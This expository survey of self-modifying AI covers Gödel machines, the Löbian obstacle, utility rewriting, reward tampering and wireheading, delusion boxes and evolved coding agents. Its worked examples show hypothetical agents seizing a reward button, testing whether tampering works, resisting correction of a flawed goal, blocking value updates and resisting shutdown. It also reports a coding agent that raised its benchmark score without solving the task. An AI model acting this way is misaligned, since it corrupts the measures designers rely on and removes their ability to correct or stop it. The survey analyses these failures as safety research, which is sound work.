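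Schmidhuber also points out that Rice's theorem is about programs that may receive infinitely many different inputs, while a machine with a limited life will receive only finitely many. In the Goldbach example, a machine that will never handle a number above a million can check all the even numbers up to a million and delete the routine, whether or not the full conjecture is provable. The time spent on this check counts as part of the search time.

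Schmidhuber also replies that humans can't do much either when there is no proof that a rewrite is useful. This is true only of people who insist on proof. Most engineers install a faster routine because it worked in trials, and they are usually right. A machine that waits for a proof gives up every improvement that can't be proved useful, and if its life is short, it also gives up those whose proofs take too long to find. Systems that test their rewrites accept improvements without proof.

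The machine's axioms may be hard to obtain. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) studies the similar problem of when an agent that learns a rule from a teacher can safely do without the teacher. In one example, the agent knows that the rule adds up some of the last three binary digits of a number and gives 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. The teacher's answers for 3, 5 and 6 are 0, 1 and 1. These answers fit both the rule "exactly one of the last two digits is 1" and the rule "the third digit from the end is 1". If the agent had asked about 1 instead of 6, it could have worked out the correct answer for every number without the teacher.

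The agent can be certain of this only because it was told which form the rule takes. Lu proves that using a correct description of this kind is a routine computation, but that no general procedure can produce one from the code of an arbitrary program. Similarly, checking a Gödel machine's proofs against its axioms is mechanical, but the designer first has to supply axioms that are true and strong enough to prove something useful.

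### The Löbian obstacle

A more specific difficulty arises when the new program will also rewrite itself based on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They were looking for agents that would approve building very similar agents, which would in turn approve similar agents, like a pattern of tiles.

Suppose a machine considers a rewrite that doubles the speed of its proof searcher. The faster searcher will accept rewrites that the present machine has never examined. A person would approve the change by arguing that the new machine acts only on proofs and that whatever it proves is true, so its rewrites will be improvements. The machine can't use this argument, because it can't prove that whatever follows from its own axioms is true.

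The reason is Löb's theorem. Let T be a consistent formal theory that includes arithmetic, and let φ be any statement. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T already proves φ. So unless a machine using T can already prove φ, it cannot show that its future proofs of φ will be reliable. The machine would therefore have to establish the value of each future rewrite in advance, and then it would have little need for a faster searcher. When φ is a false statement such as 0 = 1, proving that T's proofs of φ are reliable amounts to proving that T is consistent, which T cannot do by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

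Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study the problem using a simplified agent with a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as that of the fallback. The agent checks the proof, follows the suggestion if the proof is valid, and otherwise takes the fallback.

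Suppose the suggestion is to build a successor of the same design. To approve it, the agent needs to know that the action will install the successor and that the successor's fallback will be at least as good as its own. It may be able to prove both from what it knows about the world. But it must also know that the successor's proofs will be reliable, and by Löb's theorem it cannot prove this if the successor uses the same theory.

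### Why not let the agent trust its own proofs?

The designer could add an axiom stating that everything the agent proves is true. By Gödel's second theorem, a theory that includes this axiom about itself is inconsistent, so the agent could prove anything, including that a disastrous rewrite is safe.

Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this problem with what they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone to press a button at some point and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or leave itself unchanged and face the same choice again. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will still get pressed. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. The agent reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button.

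An agent that uses only the standard axioms of set theory can't rely on its later self in this way, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. The same obstacle therefore prevents both harmless rewrites and endless delay, and a good solution has to allow harmless rewrites without also allowing endless delay. An agent with a known last step is less exposed to the paradox, since at that step it has no later self to leave the job to.

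### How far does this apply to the Gödel machine?

Fallenstein and Soares treat the Gödel machine as a version of their agent whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. The obstacle then affects both sides of the target theorem.

On the left side, a new program that keeps a proof searcher with the same axioms will make further rewrites, and the machine can't use a general proof that these will be good. So even in Schmidhuber's seemingly simple example of doubling a subroutine's speed, the machine would need some other way to show that the extra speed will bring more reward. For example, it could prove that the time saved will go into pressing a lever.

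The right side is also a problem, because the machine can't prove that its present axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, its searcher could prove anything and might, by luck, switch to the best possible program at the next step. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on. The relaxed target theorem would not help much, because the same luck could still make carrying on better than the rewrite.

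The conclusion seems too strong for environments with a known limit on reward. Suppose the axioms state that no program can earn more than 1.2 per step, that the old program earns 1, and that every rewrite takes at least 10 steps. Then waiting one step can bring at most 1 + 89 × 1.2 = 107.8, whatever the searcher does and however bad its logic is. Switching now brings 108 if the new program has no searcher that could spoil it. The machine can therefore prove that switching now is strictly better without assuming anything about its own consistency. Schmidhuber's example of the lever works for the same reason.

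But in these cases the machine can already prove that it has found the best possible program. If the axioms allowed rewards of 1.4 per step, the bound on waiting would rise to 1 + 89 × 1.4 = 125.6, and the machine could not use it to justify a rewrite worth 108. The easiest proofs to complete are therefore for rewrites after which the machine no longer needs to improve itself. A small change, such as the trip to the supermarket, may also pass, because the same searcher runs afterwards whether or not the machine makes the change, and the machine may be able to show that the rest of its future will be much the same.

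A designer could avoid the difficulty on the right side by comparing each rewrite with a fixed fallback, such as running the old program with its searcher turned off. The old program's value of 100 is then easy to establish. But the machine would accept the rewrite worth 108 even when 5 more steps of search would have brought 124. Comparing rewrites with continued search makes the Global Optimality Theorem stronger, but it also makes the target theorem hard to prove.

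### Proposed ways round the obstacle

The simplest proposal, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss, gives each successor a slightly weaker theory. T₀ is standard set theory, T₁ is T₀ with an added axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent has reached T₀ and can approve no more by this method. A designer could start with T₁₀₀₀, but the agent would still be able to prove slightly less after each rewrite.

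Fallenstein and Soares describe a more promising method, which uses an infinite sequence of theories, each able to show that the next is reliable about a limited class of statements. The agent never runs out of theories, so the number of rewrites is unlimited. The statements must have the form "X holds at every time", where a computer can check X for each time separately. "The agent never destroys the world" has this form if the environment is computable.

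A comparison of two infinite reward totals doesn't have this form, but discounting lets us restate it so that it does. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1 and the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2. After three steps, the remaining weights add up to only 1/4, so an agent that has collected a weighted total of 1.5 will end with between 1.5 and 1.75. "Program A is at least as good as program B" then becomes the claim that, after any number of steps, the highest total still possible for A is at least as high as the total B has already collected. A computer can check this for any given number of steps if the rewards and weights are computable. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) showed that some proof-based agents can also approve similar successors in environments described by causal graphs with a particular structure. However, Fallenstein and Soares had trouble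 applying their method to the Gödel machine, because its fallback is to remain a Gödel machine.

Another response is to give up certainty. Schmidhuber notes that real hardware makes mistakes, so a realistic machine would have no certain theorems, only statements that are true with some probability. He adds that this avoids some consistency problems, since an observation can go against a prediction with probability below 1 without contradicting it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. But using probabilities isn't enough by itself. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system designed by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which used probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

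Demski and colleagues sketch proofs that certain agents that maximise expected utility have no reason to modify themselves. Their main assumption is that reward depends only on what the agent does, not on how it decides. Under this assumption, if one robot rewires its own circuits with a soldering iron, and another only pretends to but afterwards behaves exactly as the rewired robot would, both get the same reward. So for any plan that includes self-modification, there is an equally good plan without it.

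This result is easy to prove partly because the agent chooses its whole policy in one calculation, so it doesn't need to predict a later self's decisions. Agents that decide one step at a time can fail to coordinate with themselves. Suppose an agent must choose between a green and a red button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to choose red, it will choose red too, although it would earn more by choosing green both times. Demski and colleagues first rule out such cases by assumption, and admit that this amounts to assuming the agent believes its own decisions are good.

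Their assumption that reward depends only on the agent's responses also excludes much of what the Gödel machine is designed to do. Schmidhuber's utility function penalizes computation, so a program that gives the same responses with fewer instructions can have higher utility. Under their assumption, the agent would have no reason to switch to that program.

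## Can the agent gain by changing the measure itself?

An agent that can rewrite its whole program can also rewrite its utility function. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its reward is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on whether its move was legal and on who has just won. The designer expects the agent to look for good moves, but it finds a bug that lets it type a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1.

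The agent could also leave its utility function alone and alter the chess program to report a win after every move. This is reward tampering, which falsifies the reward signal, whereas utility rewriting replaces the utility function. Either way the agent gets the highest possible score and has no reason to play well, but a safeguard against utility rewriting may not prevent reward tampering.

### Judging a new measure by the old one

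Schmidhuber considers whether a Gödel machine might adopt a "bogus" utility function that predicts big rewards in the near future. He answers that the machine would first have to prove the change useful by its present function. Suppose the agent in the running example could adopt a function that gives every future a value of one million. Its later self would have no reason to do anything and would earn nothing. The million doesn't count because the machine compares its options using its present function. By that function, switching is worth 0 and carrying on is worth at least 100, so the machine cannot prove the target theorem.

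The same rule allows useful changes. Suppose an agent spends one step in ten evaluating a complicated utility function, so it earns 90 in its last 100 steps. If a simpler function would lead to the same choices and take no time to evaluate, and installing it takes 2 steps, the agent would earn 98 by switching. The gym-goer that fixed its discounting before buying a membership gained in a similar way.

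In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proves the stricter result that an idealised agent whose computation uses no resources never changes its policy, and therefore never changes its utility function or its discounting. At each step, this agent chooses an action together with the policy that will make its next choice, picking the pair with the highest expected discounted utility. Hibbard assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement.

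The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, switching to another policy were strictly better than anything the agent could do while keeping its own. Then the other policy would have to do better than the agent's own after at least one possible next input. But the agent's own policy would choose the best available pair of action and successor after that input, so no other policy could do better.

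Hibbard adds that the result doesn't stop the agent from improving its predictions. An agent can't use its current model's predictions to judge a better model of the world, but it can learn a better one from its history.

The condition about strict improvement matters because some agents rate nearly every rewrite as equal to their present program. Without the condition, an agent that rates the two as equal may choose either.

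### Three ways to value a rewrite

In a second version of their model, Everitt and colleagues let each action set the agent's next utility function instead of its next policy. The agent's next self then acts optimally according to that function. This is almost as general as letting the agent pick its policy. For any policy, there is a utility function that returns 1 if the latest action followed the policy and 0 otherwise, and an agent with that function will follow the policy.

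To value a rewrite, the agent has to decide which utility function should score later steps and which policy it expects to choose its later actions. Everitt and colleagues compare three value functions:

- Hedonistic: E[ Σ γ^(k − t) u_{k+1}(h_k) ], where the present policy chooses all later actions
- Ignorant: E[ Σ γ^(k − t) u_t(h_k) ], where the present policy chooses all later actions
- Realistic: E[ Σ γ^(k − t) u_t(h_k) ], where each later action comes from the policy the agent will have by then

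Each sum runs over all steps k from the present step t onwards, and h_k is the history up to and including step k. The agent now has the function u_t, and by the end of step k it will have adopted u_{k+1}.

Suppose γ is 0.99, so that a score of 1 at every step is worth 100. The chess agent's present program averages 0.5 per step. If the agent types the command, its later self will play carelessly and average only 0.1 by the original measure. Leaving out the step on which it types the command, the values are:

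| Value function | Keep the old function | Switch to "return 1" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 50 | 100 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 50 | 50 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 50 | 10 | Keeps the old function |

A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. Everitt and colleagues prove that always choosing the constant function 1 is optimal for such an agent after any history, because no function can return more than 1 per step. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts how its later self will act, since it still scores the future by its later functions. After the switch, the agent can lose utility only if someone restores the old function. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving and becomes hard to stop. In a milder case, it doesn't care whether anyone switches it off.

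An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function but assumes its present policy will keep making the decisions. Everitt and colleagues prove that its choice of successor never affects its estimate of a plan's value. It may therefore replace itself with a program that plays chess badly, because it sees no difference. A designer can easily build such an agent by assuming that the agent is outside the environment and that its actions cannot affect it. Hibbard's result holds even for ignorant agents, because an agent that keeps its present policy in a tie will never change. Everitt and colleagues wanted a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the agent breaks ties.

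They prove one for realistic agents. If the initial policy π₁ is optimal by the realistic value function, then for every history h that the agent actually reaches,

Q(h, π_t(h)) = Q(h, π₁(h))

Here π_t is the agent's policy at step t, and Q is the realistic value of an action under the original utility function. The agent may rewrite itself many times, but its actions are always as good as those its first policy would have chosen.

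To prove this, suppose the agent adopted a successor that would choose a worse action after at least one possible input. The agent gives every input a nonzero probability, so this mistake lowers the successor's expected value. Keeping the original policy would have avoided the loss, so an optimal agent would not have adopted the successor. An optimal agent could still adopt a successor with bad instructions for situations that the successor will never reach.

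A Gödel machine is realistic in this sense because its target theorem uses the present utility function to evaluate what will actually happen after the switch.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The agent must know what each modification does, which a robot patching its own software might not. Its first policy must be exactly optimal. Its utilities and its beliefs about the next input must also be modification-independent, meaning they depend on what the agent has done in the world but not on how it has changed itself. This last assumption excludes a direct penalty for computation, as does the assumption that Demski and colleagues make.

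Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent can make any modification at any time. This exaggerates what real agents can do, but it makes the guarantee stronger, since an agent that can change less has fewer opportunities to harm itself. They show that the designer doesn't need to penalize self-modification. Such a penalty would also discourage harmless changes, such as switching to a faster version of the same program.

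### Taking over the source of reward

None of these results prevents the agent from tampering with the signal that its utility function takes as input. Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't stop the chess agent from altering the chess program. The agent's utility function would still equal its last reward, so the tampering would count as a success under that function.

Schmidhuber's sample axiom, which adds 3 to the total when two input bits are both 1, leaves the same gap. It assumes that only external input can change those bits, so the machine can't write the 1s into its own memory. But the axiom doesn't restrict what causes that input.

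Suppose the designer sends the two 1s, a reward of 3, by pressing a button, and good work earns one press every three steps. With 100 steps left, the agent can expect a total reward of about 100. If it can take the button in 10 steps and then press it at every step, it will collect 90 × 3 = 270. An agent whose axioms describe the button accurately might prove that taking it is an improvement. Once it has the button, it also has a reason to delete its proof searcher, like the machine with the lever.

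Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, represent such shortcuts by a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action and a program for the box. The box applies the program to the world's output before the agent sees it:

o = d(o_e)

A program d converts the world's output, o_e, into the agent's input, o. At first d changes nothing. An agent that maximises reward can replace d with a program that always reports a reward of 1, the maximum. Ring and Orseau remark that a Gödel machine would not prevent this.

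They also estimate how sure the agent must be that the box exists. Let P be that probability and r̄ the average reward without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay the maximum. The agent will therefore use the box once

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work earns 0.5 per step, the agent needs to be more than 67% sure. If it earns 0.9, the threshold rises to 91% because the agent has less to gain.

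Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. An agent that wants to reach a goal defined by its inputs can write those inputs itself, and an agent that wants to predict its inputs can make them trivially predictable. Both then stop receiving accurate information about the world, whereas the reward-maximiser has to falsify only its reward and can still receive accurate information about everything else. An agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box constantly, because it learns nothing from inputs it has written. Ring and Orseau present these as arguments rather than full proofs, and they assume that the agent has already explored enough to discover the box.

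In *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning, one square of a simulated grid represents the box. An agent that visits it can replace all its rewards with the largest number the software allows, about 10¹⁶. The demonstration shows what follows from maximising reward when tampering is available, but not how easily an agent would discover such an opportunity in an environment that offered it less readily.

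### Would the agent find out?

This behaviour is commonly called wireheading, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, which means exploiting any loophole in a reward. It mentions a robot gripper that learned to hover between a camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The gripper exploited a poor test of success without altering the camera or the scoring program. A better camera angle might fix that problem, but an agent that could edit the camera's output would need a different remedy.

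*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also discusses feedback tampering, where the agent interferes with the information people use to train or update its reward program. For instance, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might design its own update that always gives the maximum reward. The paper argues that since people can see how such tricks would raise the reward, there is no reason in principle why an advanced learning system couldn't do the same.

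Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that an advanced agent would have a reason to investigate what its reward depends on. If people send a reward whenever they are satisfied, the agent's experience fits two explanations equally well. Either the reward depends on people's satisfaction, or it depends on the signal arriving, however it was sent. The argument assumes that the agent thinks of both explanations, has no strong initial bias towards the intended one, plans rationally and can test them without giving up much reward.

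In the button example, even a small chance that tampering would work justifies a test. Suppose the agent could find out whether it can take over the button by spending 2 steps without reward. If it can, it would then collect 88 × 3 = 264. If not, it would go back to work and earn 98. Testing has a higher expected total than the 100 from honest work if the agent thinks tampering has more than about a 1.2% chance of working. This threshold would be higher if a failed test had other bad consequences, such as the designer noticing and switching the agent off.

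One objection is that a trained system may not aim at reward. Training uses rewards to adjust a program, and the resulting program may pursue something that merely accompanied reward during training. So a system trained by reinforcement learning will not necessarily tamper with the measure. This objection applies less to a Gödel machine, because its designer explicitly programs it to rank futures by the reward it receives.

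### Surviving to enjoy the reward

Tampering doesn't necessarily make an agent passive. Suppose the designer would take the button back after 20 presses and return to the old arrangement. The agent would then have 70 steps left, each worth 1 instead of 3, so it could gain up to 140 in reward by preventing this.

Ring and Orseau study this motive in a model where the environment can read and change the agent's program. In an earlier companion paper, they found that a self-modifying agent can become "mortal", since it may change its code and stop pursuing its utility function. They now compare a reward-maximiser that has a delusion box with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 as long as its original code is intact and 0 otherwise.

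In the simplest case, the only alternative to the original program is a "simpleton" that sets the box to report a reward of 0. The original program always sets it to 1. The agent's reward is then 1 exactly when its code has survived, so the best plan for collecting reward is also the best plan for survival. Having only two possible programs makes it easier for these plans to coincide.

An agent that wants to use the box to satisfy a goal has a more complicated problem, because it may not see approaching dangers while it writes its own inputs. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first look for a safe state, which it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. It might also pursue its original goal without using the box if that were safer.

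Even a pure survival agent may not learn much about the world. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restores it. Once the agent thinks such an environment is likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it never finds out whether the danger has passed.

### Scoring the world instead of the signal

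If the utility function scored what happens in the world, falsifying a signal would gain the agent nothing. Hibbard proposes doing this in two steps. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and inputs. It then calculates utility from the state of the model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z), summed over all z

Here q is the model, z is a possible history of the model's internal states, and P(z | h, q) is the probability of z given what the agent has done and seen.

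In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent tries to predict a hidden bit that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent sees the bit on a display, which it can also set to any value. If it only watches the display, it predicts correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average score of 0.875. If it controls the display, it can no longer see the bit and its average falls to 0.5. Its model includes the effect of tampering, so it leaves the display alone. An agent that scored its predictions against the display would tamper with it, because it could set the display to match every prediction and average 1.

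The agent in this example has a reason to keep its observations accurate, since better information helps it score higher. Hibbard notes that this reason disappears in a completely predictable world once the agent has learned an accurate model. He demonstrates the method with two examples but doesn't prove that it works for agents in general.

The method also requires more work from the designer, who has to describe what matters before the agent has built its model of the world. In Hibbard's example, utility is 1 when a person named John Smith is healthy. The agent must find matches for "John Smith" and "healthy" in its model. If it finds none, it fails or has to keep learning, and if it finds the wrong match, it may efficiently pursue the wrong goal. Using received reward avoids this difficulty because the designer only has to specify which input carries the reward.

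An inaccurate model can also be dangerous in itself. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that a bad model causes much simpler failures than wireheading, using the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. That is true, but an agent that receives rewards can at least learn from a low reward that something has gone wrong, while an agent that scores its own model has to notice the error some other way.

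### When people are the source

A designer who wants the agent to serve people's values has to measure something that can change. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) considers an agent that uses its model to simulate how people would value each possible history. Such an agent might raise its score by making people easier to please.

If the agent always uses people's latest values, it has a motive to alter those values. The designer could instead have it base all its plans on people's values at one particular moment, and switch to a later moment from time to time. But the agent would then judge the next update by the old values, and might delete the instruction to update.

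Hibbard's solution is to compare how people before and after an action would value the same events. The difference is

δ = value given by people after the action − value given by people before it

Suppose people would rate a future at 0.6 before the action and the same future at 0.9 afterwards. Then δ is 0.3, which suggests that the action changed the people instead of improving their lives, so the agent gives the action a value of 0. If the action had instead produced a better future that people would rate at 0.9 by both their earlier and later values, δ would be 0 and the action would keep its score. The strictest version of this rule forbids a positive δ at any later time, while a looser one requires only that the average δ not be positive.

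The strict version would also rule out some good actions. A music teacher who teaches pupils to enjoy a symphony raises the value they give to hearing it, and Hibbard's rule does not distinguish this from manipulation. The agent also has to learn from past cases which future actions would break the rule. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that it will learn this correctly, and suggests that designers may have to settle for estimating the probability that it will.

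### The price of a stable measure

A realistic agent protects its utility function whether or not the function is right. Suppose a designer meant to reward a delivery robot for each parcel it delivers but accidentally rewards it for each pickup. The robot can earn 100 over its remaining life by picking up the same parcel again and again. If the designer corrects the mistake, the robot will do useful work but earn only 20 by the old measure. The robot therefore has a reason to give up as much as 80 of its reward to prevent the correction.

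Everitt and colleagues accept this consequence, although their model includes only changes that the agent makes to itself. They remark that safety against self-modification is little consolation if the original utility function is bad. The designer's mistake and the chess agent's "return 1" both depart from what the designer wanted, but the agent compares futures using only its present function, so it resists fixing the mistake as firmly as it resists switching to "return 1".

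Stability can also conflict with learning what to value. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that is supposed to learn whether its task is to gather rocks or diamonds. Suppose it currently values rocks, could gather 100 of either, and expects a 50% chance of an update that makes it value diamonds instead. Under its current utility function, accepting the update process is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 and blocking it is worth 100. Everitt and colleagues predict that a realistic agent in this position will modify itself so that it doesn't learn.

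The designer can avoid this by putting the uncertainty inside a fixed utility function. The function would give 1 for each item of the right kind, whichever kind that turns out to be. If the agent guesses, it can expect to gather 50 items of the right kind. If it spends 2 steps asking first, it will gather 98, one in each remaining step. Learning is now valuable by the agent's present measure, just as an experiment is valuable to an agent that doesn't know its environment.

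*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also starts from a true utility function that the agent doesn't know. It distinguishes the reward the agent should see from the reward it observes after any tampering with its sensor. If the agent has set the sensor to report 1, it will observe 1 whatever reward it should have seen. An agent that treats reward as evidence about what is good, and understands its sensor, can recognise that this reading is worthless as evidence.

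This solution still depends on how the agent interprets evidence. If it gives zero probability to the correct goal, no answer will change that, and once it is sure of the wrong goal, it has no reason to consider further answers. A realistic agent may also delete a sampling routine that its designer added for exploration, as in the earlier example.

### Small mistakes that grow

Real agents don't optimise perfectly, and the guarantee for realistic agents turns out to be sensitive to this. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose choices are never quite the best. They call it an ε-optimiser if its expected discounted utility is at most ε below the highest it could achieve. They then ask how much worse than optimal the agent may have become by step t, valuing the future from that step onwards. The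 expected loss can be as large as

min( ε / γ^(t − 1), 1/(1 − γ) )

where 1/(1 − γ) is the most that any agent could have lost. They prove that the loss can't exceed this bound and that some agents come within a factor of γ of it.

An agent with a discount factor gives little weight to the distant future. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t − 1) × δ at the start, so a rewrite that will do great damage much later may look like a negligible mistake today. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the agent begins within 1 of a possible 100. After 100 steps the loss may have grown to about 2.7, and by about step 460 the agent may be achieving nothing. If the agent is a hundred times more accurate, with ε = 0.01, this takes only about twice as long. An agent that discounts the future more heavily can decline faster. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 1, it could lose everything by about step 60.

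Whether this matters depends on why the designer chose to discount. If the designer really cares that little about later steps, the agent has lost at most ε by the designer's own measure. But if the designer discounted only to keep the sum finite or the calculation manageable, the agent may be useless for most of its life.

Tětek and colleagues find that, by contrast, the bound on the loss from mistakes of knowledge doesn't grow with time. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it has been modifying itself. The same holds for the bounds they give for an agent with wrong beliefs about the world or too low a discount factor. Such an agent makes the best choices by its own standard, so it has no reason to make itself worse by that standard.

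A loss that doesn't grow can still be very large. For wrong beliefs, the bound is

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

where ε is the largest error in the probability of any event at the next step. With γ = 0.99 and an error of just 0.01, this is about 99.5 out of a possible 100. Tětek and colleagues prove that the bound is at most twice the true worst case, so a 1% error at each step could cost the agent about half of everything it might have achieved. An error of 0.01 in the utility function, by comparison, costs at most 2.

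All of these are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would decline this quickly, and they assume that nobody corrects it. They suggest studying agents whose mistakes are random, since large errors might be rare, and agents that have finite lives and don't discount future reward.

The same argument is more encouraging for Schmidhuber's undiscounted sum. A loss at step 90 of a 100-step life counts in full at step 1, so an agent that starts within ε of the best possible total can't expect to lose more than ε later. But counting later losses in full also makes it much harder to be an ε-optimiser, because before accepting a rewrite, the agent would have to estimate its effects on the rest of the agent's life, including every later rewrite, to within ε.

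## What happens when improvements are tested instead of proved?

Developers of working self-modifying systems run the new program and see how well it does, rather than proving the target theorem or estimating a rewrite's effects on the rest of the agent's life. But a test only measures what a program has done so far, on the tasks in the test, so the developer has to assume some connection between test performance and future reward.

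### Reward since the last change

Six years before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber, Jieyu Zhao and Marco Wiering (1997) published the success-story algorithm, which lets an agent change itself freely. At certain checkpoints, the agent looks back and undoes any series of changes that did not raise its long-term rate of reward. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) describe this mechanism as hindsight in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*.

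Let R(t) be the total reward up to step t. Suppose the agent made a change at step v, and its last surviving change before that was at step w (or w = 0 if there was none). At a checkpoint t, the change made at v survives only if

(R(t) − R(v)) / (t − v) > (R(v) − R(w)) / (v − w)

The left side is the average reward per step since the change, and the right side is the average over the period before it. If the change fails this test, the agent restores the code it had before step v and then applies the same test to the change at w.

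Suppose the agent in the running example earned 1 per step for 100 steps and then made the rewrite, with its ten-step pause. At a checkpoint 50 steps after the rewrite began, the agent has earned 40 × 1.2 = 48, an average of 0.96 per step, so it restores the old program. At a checkpoint after 80 steps, it has earned 84, an average of 1.05, so it keeps the rewrite. The average passes 1 after 60 steps, which is also the shortest remaining lifetime for which the rewrite earns as much as the old program would have.

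The test can give the wrong answer because it measures past reward. If the checkpoint comes after 50 steps and the agent has 50 steps left, keeping the new program would bring a reward of 60, and restoring the old one would bring at most 50. Expected future reward therefore favours the new program, but the success-story algorithm still counts the finished pause against it.

Testing also doesn't show what caused a rise in reward. If the designer doubled all rewards just after a useless change, the change would survive. The program from the earlier example, which earns 2 per step but wears out the hardware after 40 steps, would also survive every checkpoint until the hardware failed.

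In return, the algorithm needs no axioms or proofs, and it works within a single life because the agent never has to repeat a trial. It also evaluates each change together with everything that followed. Suppose change A raises the agent's reward from 1 to 1.5 per step for 50 steps, and change B then reduces it to zero for 100 steps. B fails the test, and the agent undoes A as well because the average reward since A is now 75/150 = 0.5, below the earlier 1. Undoing A is a mistake if A was a harmless improvement, but sensible if A altered the way the agent makes changes and so led to B.

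### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with benchmark tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They argue that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial. A tool for running tests, for example, might help one language model and confuse another.

Their system improves coding agents, which are programs that let a language model read, write and run code. The agents rewrite the code around the language model, such as its instructions, its tools and the order of its steps, but the model itself never changes. Since this rewriting is a coding task, Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher coding score will also be better at improving itself.

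The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first holds a single simple agent that can run commands and edit files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but it never reaches zero.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
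3. The system tests this child on 10 coding tasks and, if the child copes with those, on 50 more. The strongest agents on one of the benchmarks also get a further 140.
4. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The fourth step departs from the Gödel machine, which never accepts a rewrite with lower expected utility. Keeping weaker agents turned out to be useful. Twice in the line that led to the best agent, a child scored below its parent, but later descendants scored higher than that parent.

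After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the whole benchmark. Picking the best of many agents by their scores on a few tasks tends to produce such a gap, because the top score is partly due to luck.

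Many of the useful edits were ordinary engineering. They let the agents replace part of a file instead of rewriting all of it, and make several attempts at a task before using another model call to choose one. The improvements carried over to a newer language model and to another benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, twice the original agent's score.

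Zhang and colleagues ran two comparisons to find out where the gains came from. When the original agent made all the edits, progress soon levelled off, which suggests that the evolved agents were better at editing than the original. When the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, one poor edit made later improvements harder to reach.

The system's developers have also reported a case in which an agent raised its score without solving the problem it was given. The theory of reward tampering predicts such cases, because the search keeps whatever scores well. The archive records each agent's ancestry and edits, so people can at least trace how that one happened.

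### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents partly by their own scores. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent's score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, and their Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the descendants' results instead. They borrow the biological term "clade" for an agent together with all its descendants. An agent's clade-metaproductivity, or CMP, is the score one can expect from the best member of its clade when the search ends:

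CMP(T, a) = E[ max U(a′), over all a′ in the clade of a at the end ]

Here T is the current family tree of agents, and U(a′) is the fraction of tasks that agent a′ solves. The formula assumes that the search picks its final agent by U. The expectation averages over the ways the search might continue from T, so an agent's CMP depends on the search method as well as the agent.

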